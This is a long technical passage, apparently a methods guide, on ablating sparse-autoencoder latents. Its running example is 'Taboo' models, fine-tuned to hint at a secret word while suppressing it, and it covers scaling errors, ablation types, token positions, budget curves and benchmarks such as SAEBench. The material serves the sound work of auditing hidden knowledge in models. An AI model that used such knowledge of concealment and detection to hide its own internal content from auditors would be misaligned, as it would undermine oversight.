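The first bracket is the part of the change that the latents capture. If the second bracket is larger, most of what fine-tuning changed is outside the dictionary, so ablating latents cannot test it.

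Newer SAE collections reduce the mismatch. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* has SAEs for every layer of the pretrained and instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models, which come in five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Someone starting a Taboo experiment today could fine-tune one of the instruction-tuned models and use its matching SAE, which would leave only the mismatch created by the Taboo training.

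Closing that gap requires training an SAE on the fine-tuned model's own activations, as Zehavi and colleagues do. Training a separate SAE for each secret word would make the words hard to compare, because latent 9936 would mean something different in each SAE. Training one SAE on pooled activations from all the Taboo models and the original model avoids this problem.

### Scaling, biases, precision and location

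SAE developers usually rescale activations before training, and an edit goes wrong if the code handles the scale differently. He and colleagues multiply every activation by one constant,

$$s = \frac{\sqrt{D}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x \rVert}$$

where $D$ is the number of dimensions. After training they divide the biases by $s$, so that the released SAE works on raw activations. Zehavi and colleagues instead standardise each dimension separately and leave the SAE in those units. Their edit has to multiply each dimension of the decoder direction by that dimension's standard deviation before subtracting.

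Suppose an SAE was trained on inputs scaled by $s = 0.1$, and one of its latents reads a single dimension with weight 1 and bias −2. A raw value of 30 scales to 3 and gives an activation of 1, or 10 in raw units. If the code doesn't scale the input, the activation is $30 - 2 = 28$, and the edit subtracts 28 instead of 10. A raw value of 10, which should leave the latent off, gives an activation of 8. The opposite mistake is to scale the input when the SAE's biases already include the correction. The bias is then −20, so an input scaled from 30 to 3 leaves the latent off when it should fire. A JumpReLU SAE's thresholds need the same correction as its biases.

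These mistakes and a few related ones have fairly recognisable signs:

| Mistake | What the experimenter sees |
|---|---|
| Scaling left out, with $s$ well below 1 | Far too many active latents |
| Scaling applied twice, with $s$ well below 1 | Hardly any active latents |
| Decoder bias subtracted before encoding when it shouldn't be, or the reverse | Each latent's pre-activation is off by the same amount at every token |
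| SAE attached at the wrong layer or site | Poor reconstruction, but no error message |

The bias mistake is easy to make because conventions differ. Engels and colleagues write the encoder as acting on $x - b_{\text{dec}}$, while Lieberum and colleagues write it as acting on $x$. Attaching an SAE at the wrong layer or site produces no error message because the vectors have the same number of dimensions. Llama Scope, for example, has separate SAEs for a layer's residual stream, attention output and MLP output, all of the same size. An SAE attached one layer too early may reconstruct tolerably well because neighbouring layers' residual streams are similar.

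Comparing the average number of active latents and the explained variance with the published values catches most of these errors, provided both explained variances use the same formula. He et al. divide the squared error by $\lVert x \rVert^2$ without first subtracting the mean activation. If that mean is large, their formula gives a higher explained variance than the *SharedSAE* formula for the same reconstruction.

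Low numerical precision is harder to notice. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with so few digits that it can store only even numbers between 256 and 512. If one dimension of the residual stream is 300 and the latent contributes 0.5 there, subtracting that contribution gives 299.5, which rounds back to 300. He and colleagues used bfloat16 throughout, citing evidence that activations in this format perform about as well as 32-bit ones. That evidence concerns average SAE quality, whereas an ablation depends on preserving one small difference. The code should calculate the edit in 32 bits. If the change in the stored activation still differs noticeably from the intended change, the model needs to run at higher precision from the edited layer on.

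### When zero is not a neutral value

Setting something to zero removes it only if zero means "absent". A May 2026 test on Gemma 2 2B looked for the attention head that drives a layer 12 latent, which responds to the second occurrence of a repeated word. Setting one head's output to zero cut the latent's activation by 57 per cent over 2,000 test sequences, but replacing the output with its average over the same sequences raised the activation by 7 per cent. With this replacement, no head in that layer changed the latent's activation by more than about 14 per cent, so the apparent link between this head and the latent disappeared.

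However, the experiment ablated an attention head and used the latent only to measure the effect. The result is a good reason to distrust zero ablation of heads, but a much weaker one for latents, most of which are normally zero.

Mean ablation of a latent replaces its activation with an average $\mu_i$ instead of zero:

$$x' = x - \big(f_i(x) - \mu_i\big)\,d_i$$

If a latent fires at one token in a thousand and averages 20 when it fires, its mean $\mu_i$ over all tokens is 0.02. At a typical token where it fires, zero ablation subtracts 20 and mean ablation subtracts 19.98, so choosing between them makes no practical difference. If a latent is always on and averages 20, then at a token where it reaches 21, zero ablation subtracts 21 and mean ablation subtracts 1. Zero is an unnatural value for this latent, and the two methods may well give different results.

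In a Taboo model, the "smile" latent may fire almost everywhere because of narrow training. Taking the average over the "smile" model's own replies would then leave most of the signal in place. The average should come from text without the secret, such as hints written by the original Gemma.

Another option is to suppress the latents only partly. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider et al., 2025) compared several ways of erasing a concept, such as a news category, from Gemma 2 2B and a DeepSeek model. The paper's own method multiplies each activation by $1 - \pi$, where $\pi$ is the estimated probability that the activation came from text about the target concept. The paper measured selectivity as the drop on the target concept minus the average drop on other concepts. Zeroing was the least selective method on 36 of 40 such scores for SAEs,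 and it always raised perplexity the most.

On news categories, with an SAE of about 65,000 latents, zeroing and partial suppression had nearly the same selectivity when measured by accuracy (0.602 and 0.601). But zeroing raised perplexity by 4.76, while partial suppression raised it by 0.23. After zeroing, the model's confidence also fell almost as much for other categories as for the target, which was not visible in the accuracy score.

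Some of that harm probably comes from how the latents were chosen. Fereidouni and colleagues zeroed the latents that were most active for the concept, without subtracting their activity on other text. In their part-of-speech data, more than 18 per cent of the 80 most active latents in a smaller SAE were the same for all four categories. Zeroing shared latents like these would hurt every category, and subtracting their activity on other text would have excluded many of them.

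Partial suppression is also a weaker test of whether the model needs a latent, since good hints afterwards may depend on the activation that remains. The method of Fereidouni and colleagues leaves an activation unchanged if it is more than 2.5 standard deviations from the concept's average, so the strongest activations of a "smile" latent would remain. For an ablation study, it is more informative to multiply the latent by several factors between 1 and 0 and plot the guesser's score at each. A steady fall in the score suggests that the hints depend on the latent throughout its range. If the score stays level until the factor is close to zero, then drops sharply as the text becomes incoherent, an unnatural activation is a more likely cause.

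Pushing a latent below zero is riskier than setting it to zero. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) examines earlier methods that erase objects from generated images by multiplying latents by negative numbers. Large negative multipliers pushed the activations outside their normal range and left visible artefacts, while weaker ones failed to erase the object completely. Cassano and colleagues got cleaner results by using the latents only to find the affected patches of the image, then replacing those patches' activations with ones from elsewhere in the same image.

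In text, the experimenter can similarly replace the "smile" latent's activation, at each token where it fires, with its activation at the same token when the original Gemma reads the same text. The latent takes this value in a model without the secret, so if the replacement damages the hints as much as setting the latent to zero does, the damage is unlikely to come from zero being unnatural.

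## Choosing the token positions

The position set, $P$, contains the token positions where the hook ablates the latents. If $P$ contains every position, the experiment tests whether the model depends on the latents at all. A smaller set tests where the model depends on them, but it also leaves more unedited positions from which the model can recover the concept.

Zero ablation has no effect where a latent is inactive, so ablating a latent at all tokens is the same as ablating it only where it is active. The share of tokens affected varies by latent. *Many Are My Names* describes two latents in Gemma 3 4B that lead the model to write as a character instead of an assistant. One is active on 1 to 3 per cent of tokens, mainly at a line break between turns. The other is active on 21 to 43 per cent, over continuous spans of the character's speech.

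### What each position set tests

| Position set | If the hints get worse | If they stay as good |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | The model needs the latents somewhere | The latents are unnecessary at this layer, or something else supplies the word |
| Prompt only | The reply depends on what the latents added while the model read the prompt | The model can compute the word again while replying |
| Reply only | The model needs the latents while it writes | Copies of the word in the prompt may be enough |
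| Last prompt token | The model had prepared something there before writing | The word matters later, or reaches the reply another way |
| Tokens naming an entity | The model reads the attribute from the name | Attention has already moved the attribute, or other words supply it |
| Tokens where the latent fires hardest | Its strongest activations matter | Weaker activations are enough, or the strong ones have no effect |
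| Tokens where the logit lens peaks | The word is readable there and the model uses it | The word is readable there but unused, or has a backup |
| Tokens above a threshold | Strong activations matter wherever they occur | Activations below the threshold may be enough |

The experimenter should ablate the latents at all token positions first. If the hints remain, they will probably also remain after ablation at any smaller set of positions, and the experimenter should reconsider the choice of latents or layer.

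Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* that Taboo models represent their secret word even before they start giving hints, so the reply is not necessarily the natural place to edit. They trained Taboo models for "moon", "ship" and "snow" on four base models. They then examined every token with a natural language autoencoder, in which one model describes an activation in words and another rebuilds the activation from the description. The descriptions named the secret word at 14 to 27 per cent of tokens.

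All three versions of a base model received the same user messages and chat template, which contained none of the three words. The descriptions still named the model's own word at 12 to 25 per cent of these tokens, and another version's word at 2.8 per cent at most. The word is therefore readable before the model has given any hint, and ablating latents only in the reply leaves copies of it at these positions, where the model can still use them through attention.

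The prompt also carries information about the game. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) searched descriptions of Taboo models' activations for vocabulary such as "secret word" and "hint". In Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, this vocabulary appeared mostly in descriptions of the prompt's prefix. In Gemma 3 12B, it appeared only at an "a" in the system prompt. If some of the ablated latents represent the game, ablating them only in the prompt could ruin the hints by making the model stop playing, even if it still represents the secret word.

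The last prompt token is easy to find in any chat, and information seems to gather there in later layers. In *Many Are My Names*, the number of latents that passed the filters at the final line break before the reply rose from 18 at layer 9 to 90 at layer 22.

The logit lens peaks are harder to interpret. Many of the peaks Cywiński and colleagues found are at tokens such as "a" and "the". A noun like "smile" fits well after "a", so part of the peak may come from grammar. The trained suppression of the word may also act most strongly at these tokens, so an ablation there could interfere with the suppression without affecting the hints.

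A threshold rule edits a token only if the latent's activation there exceeds some value $\tau$. Suppose the activations over six tokens are 0, 3, 12, 0, 5 and 1. With $\tau = 4$, the rule removes the 12 and the 5, which make up 17 of the total 21. If the hints survive, the remaining activation of 4 may have been enough to produce them. With $\tau = 0$, the rule is equivalent to ablating at every token. The condition can also depend on something other than the ablated latent, such as the word's probability under the lens. Work on removing knowledge from models uses such conditions to spare unrelated text.

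### How a concept comes back

*Many Are My Names* used steering instead of ablation partly because, it argues, a model attends to the same information at several tokens, so behaviour that disappears when one token is edited can be rebuilt from another. In its tests, ablating a single latent rarely changed the behaviour already linked to that latent. The paper gives no figures for this, and its other explanation, that several latents share one concept, would produce the same result. The argument is still a good reason to distrust a null result from ablating at only a few positions.

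In a Taboo model, the word can come back in at least three ways:

- **From unedited tokens.** Attention above the edited layer can copy the word from any earlier token outside $P$.
- **From earlier layers.** The layers below the hook can compute the word again at each new token, perhaps directly from the fine-tuned weights, without a surviving copy to read.
- **From hints already written.** If the reply already mentions photos and dentists, the model can infer "smile" from the text, much as the guesser does.

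Including the earlier tokens in $P$ stops the model from copying the word from them, and including each new token removes what the earlier layers computed there. To stop the model from inferring the word from hints, the ablation must start before the first hint. Even then, layers after the edited one may reintroduce the word, which no choice of positions at a single layer can prevent.

An edit at one token also affects later tokens less when it is made in a deeper layer. Noël zeroed single latents at one token and measured the change in the model's next-token distribution at that token and three tokens later. The table gives the later change as a fraction of the immediate one, for SAEs at four depths of a 26-layer Gemma model.

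| Layer | Effect three tokens later, relative to the immediate effect |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.384 |
| 12 | 0.360 |
| 19 | 0.078 |
| 24 | 0.021 |

One plausible reason is that a deep edit leaves few attention layers to carry the change to later tokens, but Noël's more specific predictions about this failed, and Noël does not claim to have established the mechanism. Layer 32 of 42, where Cywiński and colleagues read the secret words, is about as deep as layer 20 of 26. Zeroing the "smile" latent there at one token would probably have little effect a few words later, even if zeroing it at every token had a large effect. Hints run over many tokens, so finding no effect from one token is especially weak evidence at this depth that the latent doesn't matter.

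Comparing the prompt-only, reply-only and all-tokens ablations can reveal whether one part of the conversation backs up the other. Let $R$ again be the share of the guesser's signal that survives. If $R$ is 0.65 after ablating only at prompt tokens, 0.65 after ablating only at reply tokens and 0.3 after ablating at both, the losses add up. If the values are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.3, either part can almost replace the other, and testing them only separately would wrongly suggest that neither matters.

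### Replaying a transcript or generating freely

Token positions chosen from a run of the unedited model stop being valid as soon as the edited model writes something different. For example, a latent might fire hardest at the third and seventeenth tokens of the original reply, and a new run might ablate it at those positions. If the edited model begins with another phrase, the latent may be off at the new third token, and the new reply may end before the seventeenth.

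One solution is to keep the text fixed. The experimenter feeds the original reply to the edited model token by token, whatever the model would have written itself, and measures how much less likely the hint words become. If $H$ contains the tokens of those words, the average loss is

$$\Delta_P = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H}\Big[\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - \log p_P(y_t \mid y_{<t})\Big]$$

where $p$ is the intact model's probability, $p_P$ is the probability with the edit at positions $P$, and $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. Every condition then has exactly the same tokens, and one pass is enough to test each position set.

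A fixed text also makes it possible to choose positions by their predicted effect. The attribution formula used for ranking latents sums over tokens. Without that sum, it gives the predicted change in the readout $m$ from each token separately:

$$\Delta m_{t} \approx -\sum_{i \in S} f_{i,t}\,\big(d_i \cdot \nabla_{x_t} m\big)$$

The tokens with the largest predicted drops are better candidates than those with the strongest activations, because the gradient accounts for how later layers use the latent. The experimenter should choose the tokens using one set of replies and test the resulting rule on others.

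A fixed transcript still contains the original hints, which the edited model can use to predict later ones. After "dentists, photos and", for example, it may still assign a high probability to "happiness". A small $\Delta_P$ late in the reply is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't need the latents, and the experimenter should look at the first hint separately. The measure also penalises a model that would have given a different but equally good hint.

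The other solution is an online rule, which decides whether to edit each token as the model generates it, using only the text so far and the current activations. "The five tokens where the latent activates most strongly in the reply" is not an online rule, because the experimenter can't identify them until the reply is finished. The experimenter can approximate it by setting $\tau$ near the fifth-highest activation in typical unedited replies. Rules such as "every 'a' and 'the'" or "the first ten tokens of the reply" also work on any text.

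Earlier edits can change a new token's activation at layer $L$ only by changing the text. But if the ablation works and the model starts hinting at something else, the latent may fire less often and trigger fewer edits, and the word could then return. The results for each condition should include the number of edited tokens and the total activation removed.

Free generation is closer to what the experiment is meant to test, because the guesser reads hints that the edited model wrote itself. Replaying takes less compute and is less noisy, so it suits comparing many position sets. A useful compromise is to replay the conversation up to one token, edit there, and let the model continue. Several studies of rhyme, described below, use this design.

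### The token where a latent fires hardest

Researchers who ablate one latent at one token usually pick the token where the latent activates most strongly. Noël showed that the token chosen this way depends heavily on the SAE. Noël used six TopK SAEs for each of two models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B, all at layer 12. Each model's six SAEs started from the same initial weights, so that a given latent would represent the same thing in each, and differed in a single training choice, such as the learning rate, the sparsity or the order of the text.

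Two of these SAEs had the same top token for only 13.9 per cent of latents in Gemma 2 2B and 11.3 per cent in Gemma 3 1B. In Gemma 2 2B, choosing at random among the tokens where each latent fires would give 3.5 per cent agreement, about a quarter of the observed rate. Agreement fell with more text because there were more candidate tokens, dropping in Gemma 2 2B from 18.1 per cent with 96 sequences to 10.0 per cent with 1,536.

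The problem also affects published SAEs. Noël matched latents across six Gemma Scope SAEs by the similarity of their decoder directions. In each pair of SAEs, 30 to 48 per cent of matched latents had the same top token. Even among nearly identical latents, with a cosine similarity above 0.9, the figure was only about 60 per cent.

Noël then measured how much this affects ablation results. The effect of zeroing a latent varies between latents, SAEs and tokens. Part of the variance is an interaction between latent and SAE, which a researcher would normally take to mean that different latents are important in different SAEs. Noël computed the interaction variance twice for the same latents, first with each SAE's own top tokens and then with tokens where the latent fires in all six SAEs.

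| Model | Each SAE's own tokens | Shared tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 11.9% | 2.4% |

Most of the apparent disagreement between SAEs therefore came from measuring at different tokens. The method reports negative estimates as zero, so 0.0 per cent means an amount too small to detect. The rule for choosing the shared tokens favoured those where all six SAEs activated fairly strongly, which might have exaggerated the reduction. A less selective rule again gave 0.0 per cent in Gemma 2 2B but 6.3 per cent in Gemma 3 1B, so about half of the reduction in Gemma 3 1B depended on the rule.

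Noël also attributes 67.4 per cent of the variance to position (differences between tokens for the same latent in the same SAE), more than to the latent, the SAE and their interaction together. This figure needs more caution than the others because it comes from an early run on 96 sequences, in which each SAE used its own tokens, and Noël's later results supersede that run. Noël reports withdrawing several other findings that looked solid on 96 sequences but disappeared on 384. Since the tokens came from different texts, the 67.4 per cent also includes differences between texts, not only between places in a text.

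Choosing the tokens where a latent activates most strongly doesn't seem to solve the problem. A latent's activation, the rank of that activation and the token's place in the text together explained only 0.5 per cent of the variation in effect between tokens. Noël measured at most six tokens per latent, all with strong activations, and the strongest of these was a poor guide to which had the largest effect. The result doesn't show that weak activations matter as much as strong ones.

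The experiment has other limits. Both models are Gemmas, and Noël trained the SAEs on 12 million tokens, compared with billions for Gemma Scope. The comparison with shared tokens kept only 55 per cent of the latents in one model and 35 per cent in the other, because the rest had too few tokens in common. The experiment measured the change in the next-token distribution on Wikipedia text, which is very different from testing whether a model can still hint at a word. A Taboo study should report which tokens it edits and use the same ones when comparing two SAEs. Otherwise, one SAE's "smile" latent may seem to matter more than another's because the experimenter ablated them at different words.

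### Tokens that name an entity

Some concepts have a more obvious location. When a prompt names a person or a film, the model has to work out what it knows about the name before it can answer a question. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for SAE latents that mark this step in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. For each latent they computed

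$$s = f^{\text{known}} - f^{\text{unknown}}$$

where the two terms are the fractions of known and unknown entities on whose last token the latent fires. In the 2B model, the best latents appeared around layer 9, and some worked for basketball players, films, cities and songs alike. One latent fired on "LeBron James", and its counterpart fired on the invented player "Wilson Brown".

Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of the 2B model at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's turn. Adding the unknown-entity direction made the model refuse almost every question. As a control, they steered with ten random latents. They also changed every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along the unknown-entity direction, and refusals fell sharply.

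The removal covered every token and layer, so it shows that the direction matters but not where. The steering covered the name and the end of the turn together, so it doesn't isolate the name either. Activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from another prompt, gives better evidence for the location. Early attention heads gather the name into its last token, and later heads carry the relevant facts from there to the end of the prompt. Steering with the entity latents disrupted the later heads' attention to the name.

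An ablation on the last token of a name can come at too early a layer, before the model has assembled the name, or at too late a layer. A null result at one layer could mean either, so the experimenter should repeat the ablation at several layers and also try the last prompt token. A Taboo chat has no direct equivalent of the name's tokens, because no token in it names the secret word.

### A rhyme planned at the line break

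*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes the best-known case of a concept that matters at one token. Asked for a rhyming couplet starting with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

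These features came from a cross-layer transcoder, not an SAE. It learns to imitate the part of each layer that processes one token at a time, and each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to several later ones. The edit was also stronger than zero ablation, because Lindsey and colleagues pushed the "rabbit" and "habit" features below zero while adding a feature for "green". They repeated this at each token in turn, and only the edit at the line break changed the probability of the final word.

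When the model wrote the whole line after such an edit, it often wrote a different sentence that led naturally to the new word. Across 25 random poems, the line ended with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. However, features for planned words turned up in only about half of the poems examined. Perhaps the transcoder lacked the right features for the others, or the model does not always plan.

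Later work on open models suggests that the line break is often the wrong place to edit. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested whether a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activation at a token, and whether replacing that activation with one from a poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme. In the largest Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models tested, a probe could predict the rhyme at the line break. Replacing the activation there redirected the rhyme only in Gemma 3 27B, where it worked up to 63 per cent of the time. In that model, the rhyme depended on the last word of the first line until about layer 30, and on the line break after that. In the other two models, it depended on the last word at every layer.

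Choosing positions with a probe or the logit lens could easily lead to editing the line break in all three models. The edit would do nothing in two of them, which would show only that those models don't use what the probe can read at that token. They may still represent the rhyme somewhere.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) also found that steering at the last word consistently changed the rhyme. They steered 23 open models at one token, either the last word or the line break, and then let each model write the next line freely. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that Qwen 3 models often rhyme successfully when they complete couplets but do little planning.

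*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) repeated the original sweep over tokens with public transcoders on four small models. In each of seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, only one token had an effect, as in Claude. But that token was the last one in the prompt in six cases and the one before it in the seventh, and the line break had no effect. The prompts ended just before the rhyming word, so the effective token was only one or two tokens before the word being measured. An earlier paper, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026), had called this token the planning site, but a later version of that paper corrected the claim.

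Jacopin also tested whether the final token would look special for any edit, by injecting random features in place of the rhyme feature at every token. In 25 of 30 draws, the random features also had their largest effect on their own word at the final token. The location of the peak was therefore uninformative, but its size was informative in two of the three cases tested, where the random features had far smaller effects than the real one. The suppressed rhyme features were inactive at the final token, so setting them to zero there would have changed nothing. This is a reason not to use steering results to choose where to ablate.

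When Jacopin edited the line break and let the model write the whole line, the injected word was the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme six words later stayed the same. Replacing the line break's entire activation at every layer gave a different rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the edit. The models had at most 2.6 billion parameters, so these findings don't contradict the result for Claude. They do show how researchers who measure only the next token can mistake an effect on that token for control over the rest of the text.

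### Random positions as a control

If ablating the "smile" latent at five chosen tokens halves the guesser's signal, ablating it at any five tokens might have done the same. The control repeats the experiment at five random positions, and the comparison depends on how they are sampled.

**The random comparison tokens must be ones where the latent fires.** If the latent is active at 20 of 80 tokens, five tokens drawn from the whole reply will include only one or two active ones on average, so the chosen set will do better almost automatically. Noël's figure of 3.5 per cent for chance agreement is also based on draws from active tokens only.

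**Random comparison tokens should come from the same part of the conversation as the chosen tokens.** Torrielli and colleagues compared ways of picking tokens whose descriptions would be relevant to an audit. A simple ranking based on chat structure, such as whether a token belongs to the user's message or the reply, beat the best single signal from the model's computation in 12 of 14 combinations of model and dataset. A position rule may therefore beat random tokens only because it favours the reply over the template. Distance also matters, because a token just before the first hint can affect every hint, while one near the end of the reply can affect almost nothing.

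**The edits should remove similar amounts.** For a position set $P$, the total size of the edit is

$$A(P) = \sum_{t \in P}\Big\lVert \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x_t)\,d_i \Big\rVert$$

If the chosen tokens are those where the latent fires most strongly, ablating it at five random tokens will remove less activation. The experimenter can add random tokens until the totals match, or report both the raw effect and the effect per unit of activation removed. These two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. In Noël's comparison, rarely firing latents had 0.68 times the raw effect of similar latents from an untrained SAE, but 1.69 times the effect per unit removed.

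On a fixed transcript, the experimenter can draw 20 random sets of positions with little compute. If the chosen set were no different from a random one, it would have a 1 in 21 chance, just under 5 per cent, of doing more damage than all 20. In free generation, the random positions must also be chosen as the text is generated. If the real rule edits about 5 of every 20 tokens where the latent fires, the control can edit each such token with a probability of 0.25.

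If $R$ is 0.5 with the chosen tokens and 0.95 with random ones, the choice of positions matters. If $R$ is 0.5 with both, the model depends on the latent at many tokens, and the number of tokens edited probably matters more than which ones they are.

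## Choosing how many latents to ablate, and the controls

The latent budget is the number of latents ablated together. If ablating five latents leaves the hints intact, the budget might have been one latent too small to disrupt them. A budget of 500 might disrupt the hints almost regardless of which latents are chosen. No single budget avoids both problems, so it is better to try a range of budgets and compare each with a control that removes about as much of something irrelevant.

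### The budget curve

The experimenter ranks the latents, preferably by attribution, and then ablates the top 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on in separate runs. Doubling the number each time covers the range from 1 to 512 latents in ten runs. The ranking has to stay fixed so that each set contains the one before it, and the test prompts should differ from those used for ranking.

Let $R(n)$ be the share of the guesser's signal that survives after ablating the top $n$ latents, and $R_{\text{rand}}(n)$ the share that survives after ablating $n$ matched random latents. The part of the loss specific to the chosen latents is

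$$G(n) = R_{\text{rand}}(n) - R(n)$$

Suppose $R$ is 0.4 after ablating 16 latents and 0.1 after ablating 256, while ablating the random sets gives 0.95 and 0.35. The gap $G$ is then 0.55 at 16 latents and 0.25 at 256. The larger ablation removed more of the word, but general damage could explain all of the further drop in $R$.

Each common shape of the curve has more than one possible cause:

| Shape | Possible causes | How to tell them apart |
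|---|---|---|
| Early drop | A few latents carry most of the effect, or one of them is a general latent the model needs for any text | Check coherence and the hints for a second word |
| Slow decline | Many latents each contribute a little, or the ranking mixes important latents with inert ones | Rank the latents by another method and repeat |
| Plateau | The readout has reached its floor, the added latents are off in these texts, or the remaining signal is outside the latents | Compare with the floor and plot how much activation each budget removes |
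| Reversal | Lower-ranked latents push the other way, or damaged text reveals the word | Ablate the later latents alone and read the replies |

A curve can also stay flat at first and drop later, as one would expect if several latents back each other up. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, use a measure that can help identify this. They replaced the activations at several layers with SAE reconstructions and subtracted the sum of the single-layer losses from the joint loss. The same calculation works for latents. If $L_S$ is the signal lost when the experimenter ablates set $S$, and $L_i$ the signal lost when they ablate latent $i$ alone, then

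$$I_S = L_S - \sum_{i \in S} L_i$$

A clearly positive $I_S$ suggests that some latents act as backups for others, because ablating them together has a larger effect than expected from ablating them separately. A negative value suggests that their effects overlap or that the readout is close to its floor.

Small bumps in a budget curve are usually noise. With 100 independent replies per budget and a guesser that is right about half the time, each point has a standard error of five percentage points, so two budgets have to differ by about 14 points for the difference to be convincing. Using the same prompts and random seeds at every budget reduces this noise somewhat.

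### A slow decline in a copying task

The May 2026 test on Gemma 2 2B, which found that zeroing and averaging an attention head gave different results, also included a budget curve. The task was induction, in which token A is followed by token B, A appears again later, and the model has to predict B. The author trained a TopK SAE with about 16,000 latents at layer 12 and ranked its latents by how much more active they were on 2,000 such sequences than on control text. With the SAE's reconstruction in place, the model predicted B correctly about 58 per cent of the time.

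| Latents ablated | Accuracy lost (points) | Further loss per added latent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 0.42 |
| 25 | 8.9 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 10.1 | 0.05 |

Ablating 50 random latents lowered accuracy by less than one point. The top five latents account for about a quarter of the effect of ablating the top 50, so no small group accounts for most of it. Ablating more than 25 latents has little further effect, although the model still correctly answers most of the questions it got right before. The remaining accuracy depends on latents lower in the ranking, the reconstruction error, or other parts of the model.

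This is a small study by one author, and the size of the effect is uncertain. When the author retrained the SAE from two other random seeds, ablating the top 50 latents caused drops of 18.8 and 12.2 points. The study also ranked latents by activation contrast, which often puts latents with little effect near the top, so a better ranking of the same latents might have produced a steeper curve. Someone who gets a slow decline in a Taboo model should repeat the ablation with an attribution ranking before concluding that the secret word is spread over many latents.

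### A reversal when lower-ranked latents push the other way

Tiwari and colleagues found that ablating more latents flipped more True or False answers only up to a point. They ablated latents that ranked highly for both probe alignment and gradient. The share of answers that flipped rose from 13 per cent with 16 latents to a peak of 31 per cent with 96, then fell to 10 per cent with all 126 latents on the shared list. An experiment that tested only the full set would have underestimated how much these latents affect the answers.

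The average signed margin followed the same path, falling from 2.28 to 0.10 with 96 latents ablated and rising back to 1.87 with 126. The paper labels this a probe margin but uses it to judge how confident the model's answers are. The average absolute margin stayed between 1.7 and 2.8, so Tiwari and colleagues reject the explanation that the ablation broke the model. They conclude that the lowest-ranked latents push the answer in the opposite direction, so removing them cancels part of the earlier effect.

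Their rankings make this likely, because both use absolute values. A latent that pushes strongly toward False scores as highly as one that pushes strongly toward True, and ablating them together can leave the answer roughly unchanged. Ablating only the last 30 latents would test this explanation, since the margin should rise if it is right.

For a Taboo model, the simplest precaution is to keep the sign of the attribution and ablate only latents whose removal should make the hints worse. Latents with the opposite sign are best ablated in a separate run, because some of them may be part of how the model learned to suppress the word, and ablating those could make the hints more revealing.

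Noise can also make ablating more latents appear less effective. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, studied how Llama 3.3 70B responds when researchers steer it toward an irrelevant topic. Occasionally the model interrupts itself with something like "wait, that's not right" and gives a better answer. On 20 held-out prompts, it did this in 5.0 per cent of replies. Zeroing 8 latents associated with self-correction lowered the rate to 2.9 per cent, zeroing a separate group of 18 lowered it to 3.3 per cent, and zeroing all 26 lowered it only to 3.8 per cent. Each condition had about 240 replies, so these rates correspond to roughly 12, 7, 8 and 9 successful corrections. A difference of two replies is too small to suggest that the two groups of latents counteract each other.

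### Two benchmarks that sweep the budget

The best-known budget curves come from two tests for comparing SAEs, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP). Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, introduced TPP and automated an earlier method to make SCR. Both tests train linear probes, rank latents by how much they contribute to a probe, and zero the top $n$. The ranking score for latent $i$ is

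$$I_i = (d_i \cdot w)\,(\bar f_i^{\,+} - \bar f_i^{\,-})$$

where $w$ is the probe's weight vector and the bracket is the latent's average activation on text with the concept minus its average on text without it. The score therefore combines alignment with activation contrast.

SCR starts from a classifier with a deliberate flaw. In one version, the researchers train it to separate professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it can succeed by detecting gender. They then zero the latents that contribute most to a gender probe and test the classifier on a balanced set. The score is

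$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

where $A_{\text{biased}}$ is the accuracy before the ablation and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is that of a probe trained directly for profession. If the biased classifier is right 60 per cent of the time, the oracle 95 per cent, and the classifier after ablation 74 per cent, the score is 0.4.

TPP uses several related classes, such as four professions, with one probe for each. The experimenter zeroes the top latents for class $i$ and measures the drop in accuracy $D_{i,j}$ of the probe for class $j$. With $m$ classes, the score is

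$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}\Big(D_{i,i} - \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j \ne i} D_{i,j}\Big)$$

A high score means that each ablation damages its own probe and spares the others.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) included both tests in *SAEBench*, which has become the standard suite for evaluating SAEs. They chose zero ablation because it is a stricter test than steering. Steering a few latents can change a model's behaviour even when many others also represent the concept, whereas zeroing latents removes the concept only if the set includes every latent that represents it.

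Neither paper gives a principled way to choose $n$, the number of latents to ablate. In 2024, the researchers raised $n$ until different SAEs had significantly different scores. They found that larger models needed a larger $n$, and called choosing the best $n$ an open problem. They mostly reported results for up to 50 latents. The *SAEBench* paper tested values of $n$ from 5 to 500 and focused on 20 because that is a practical number of latents to examine by hand.

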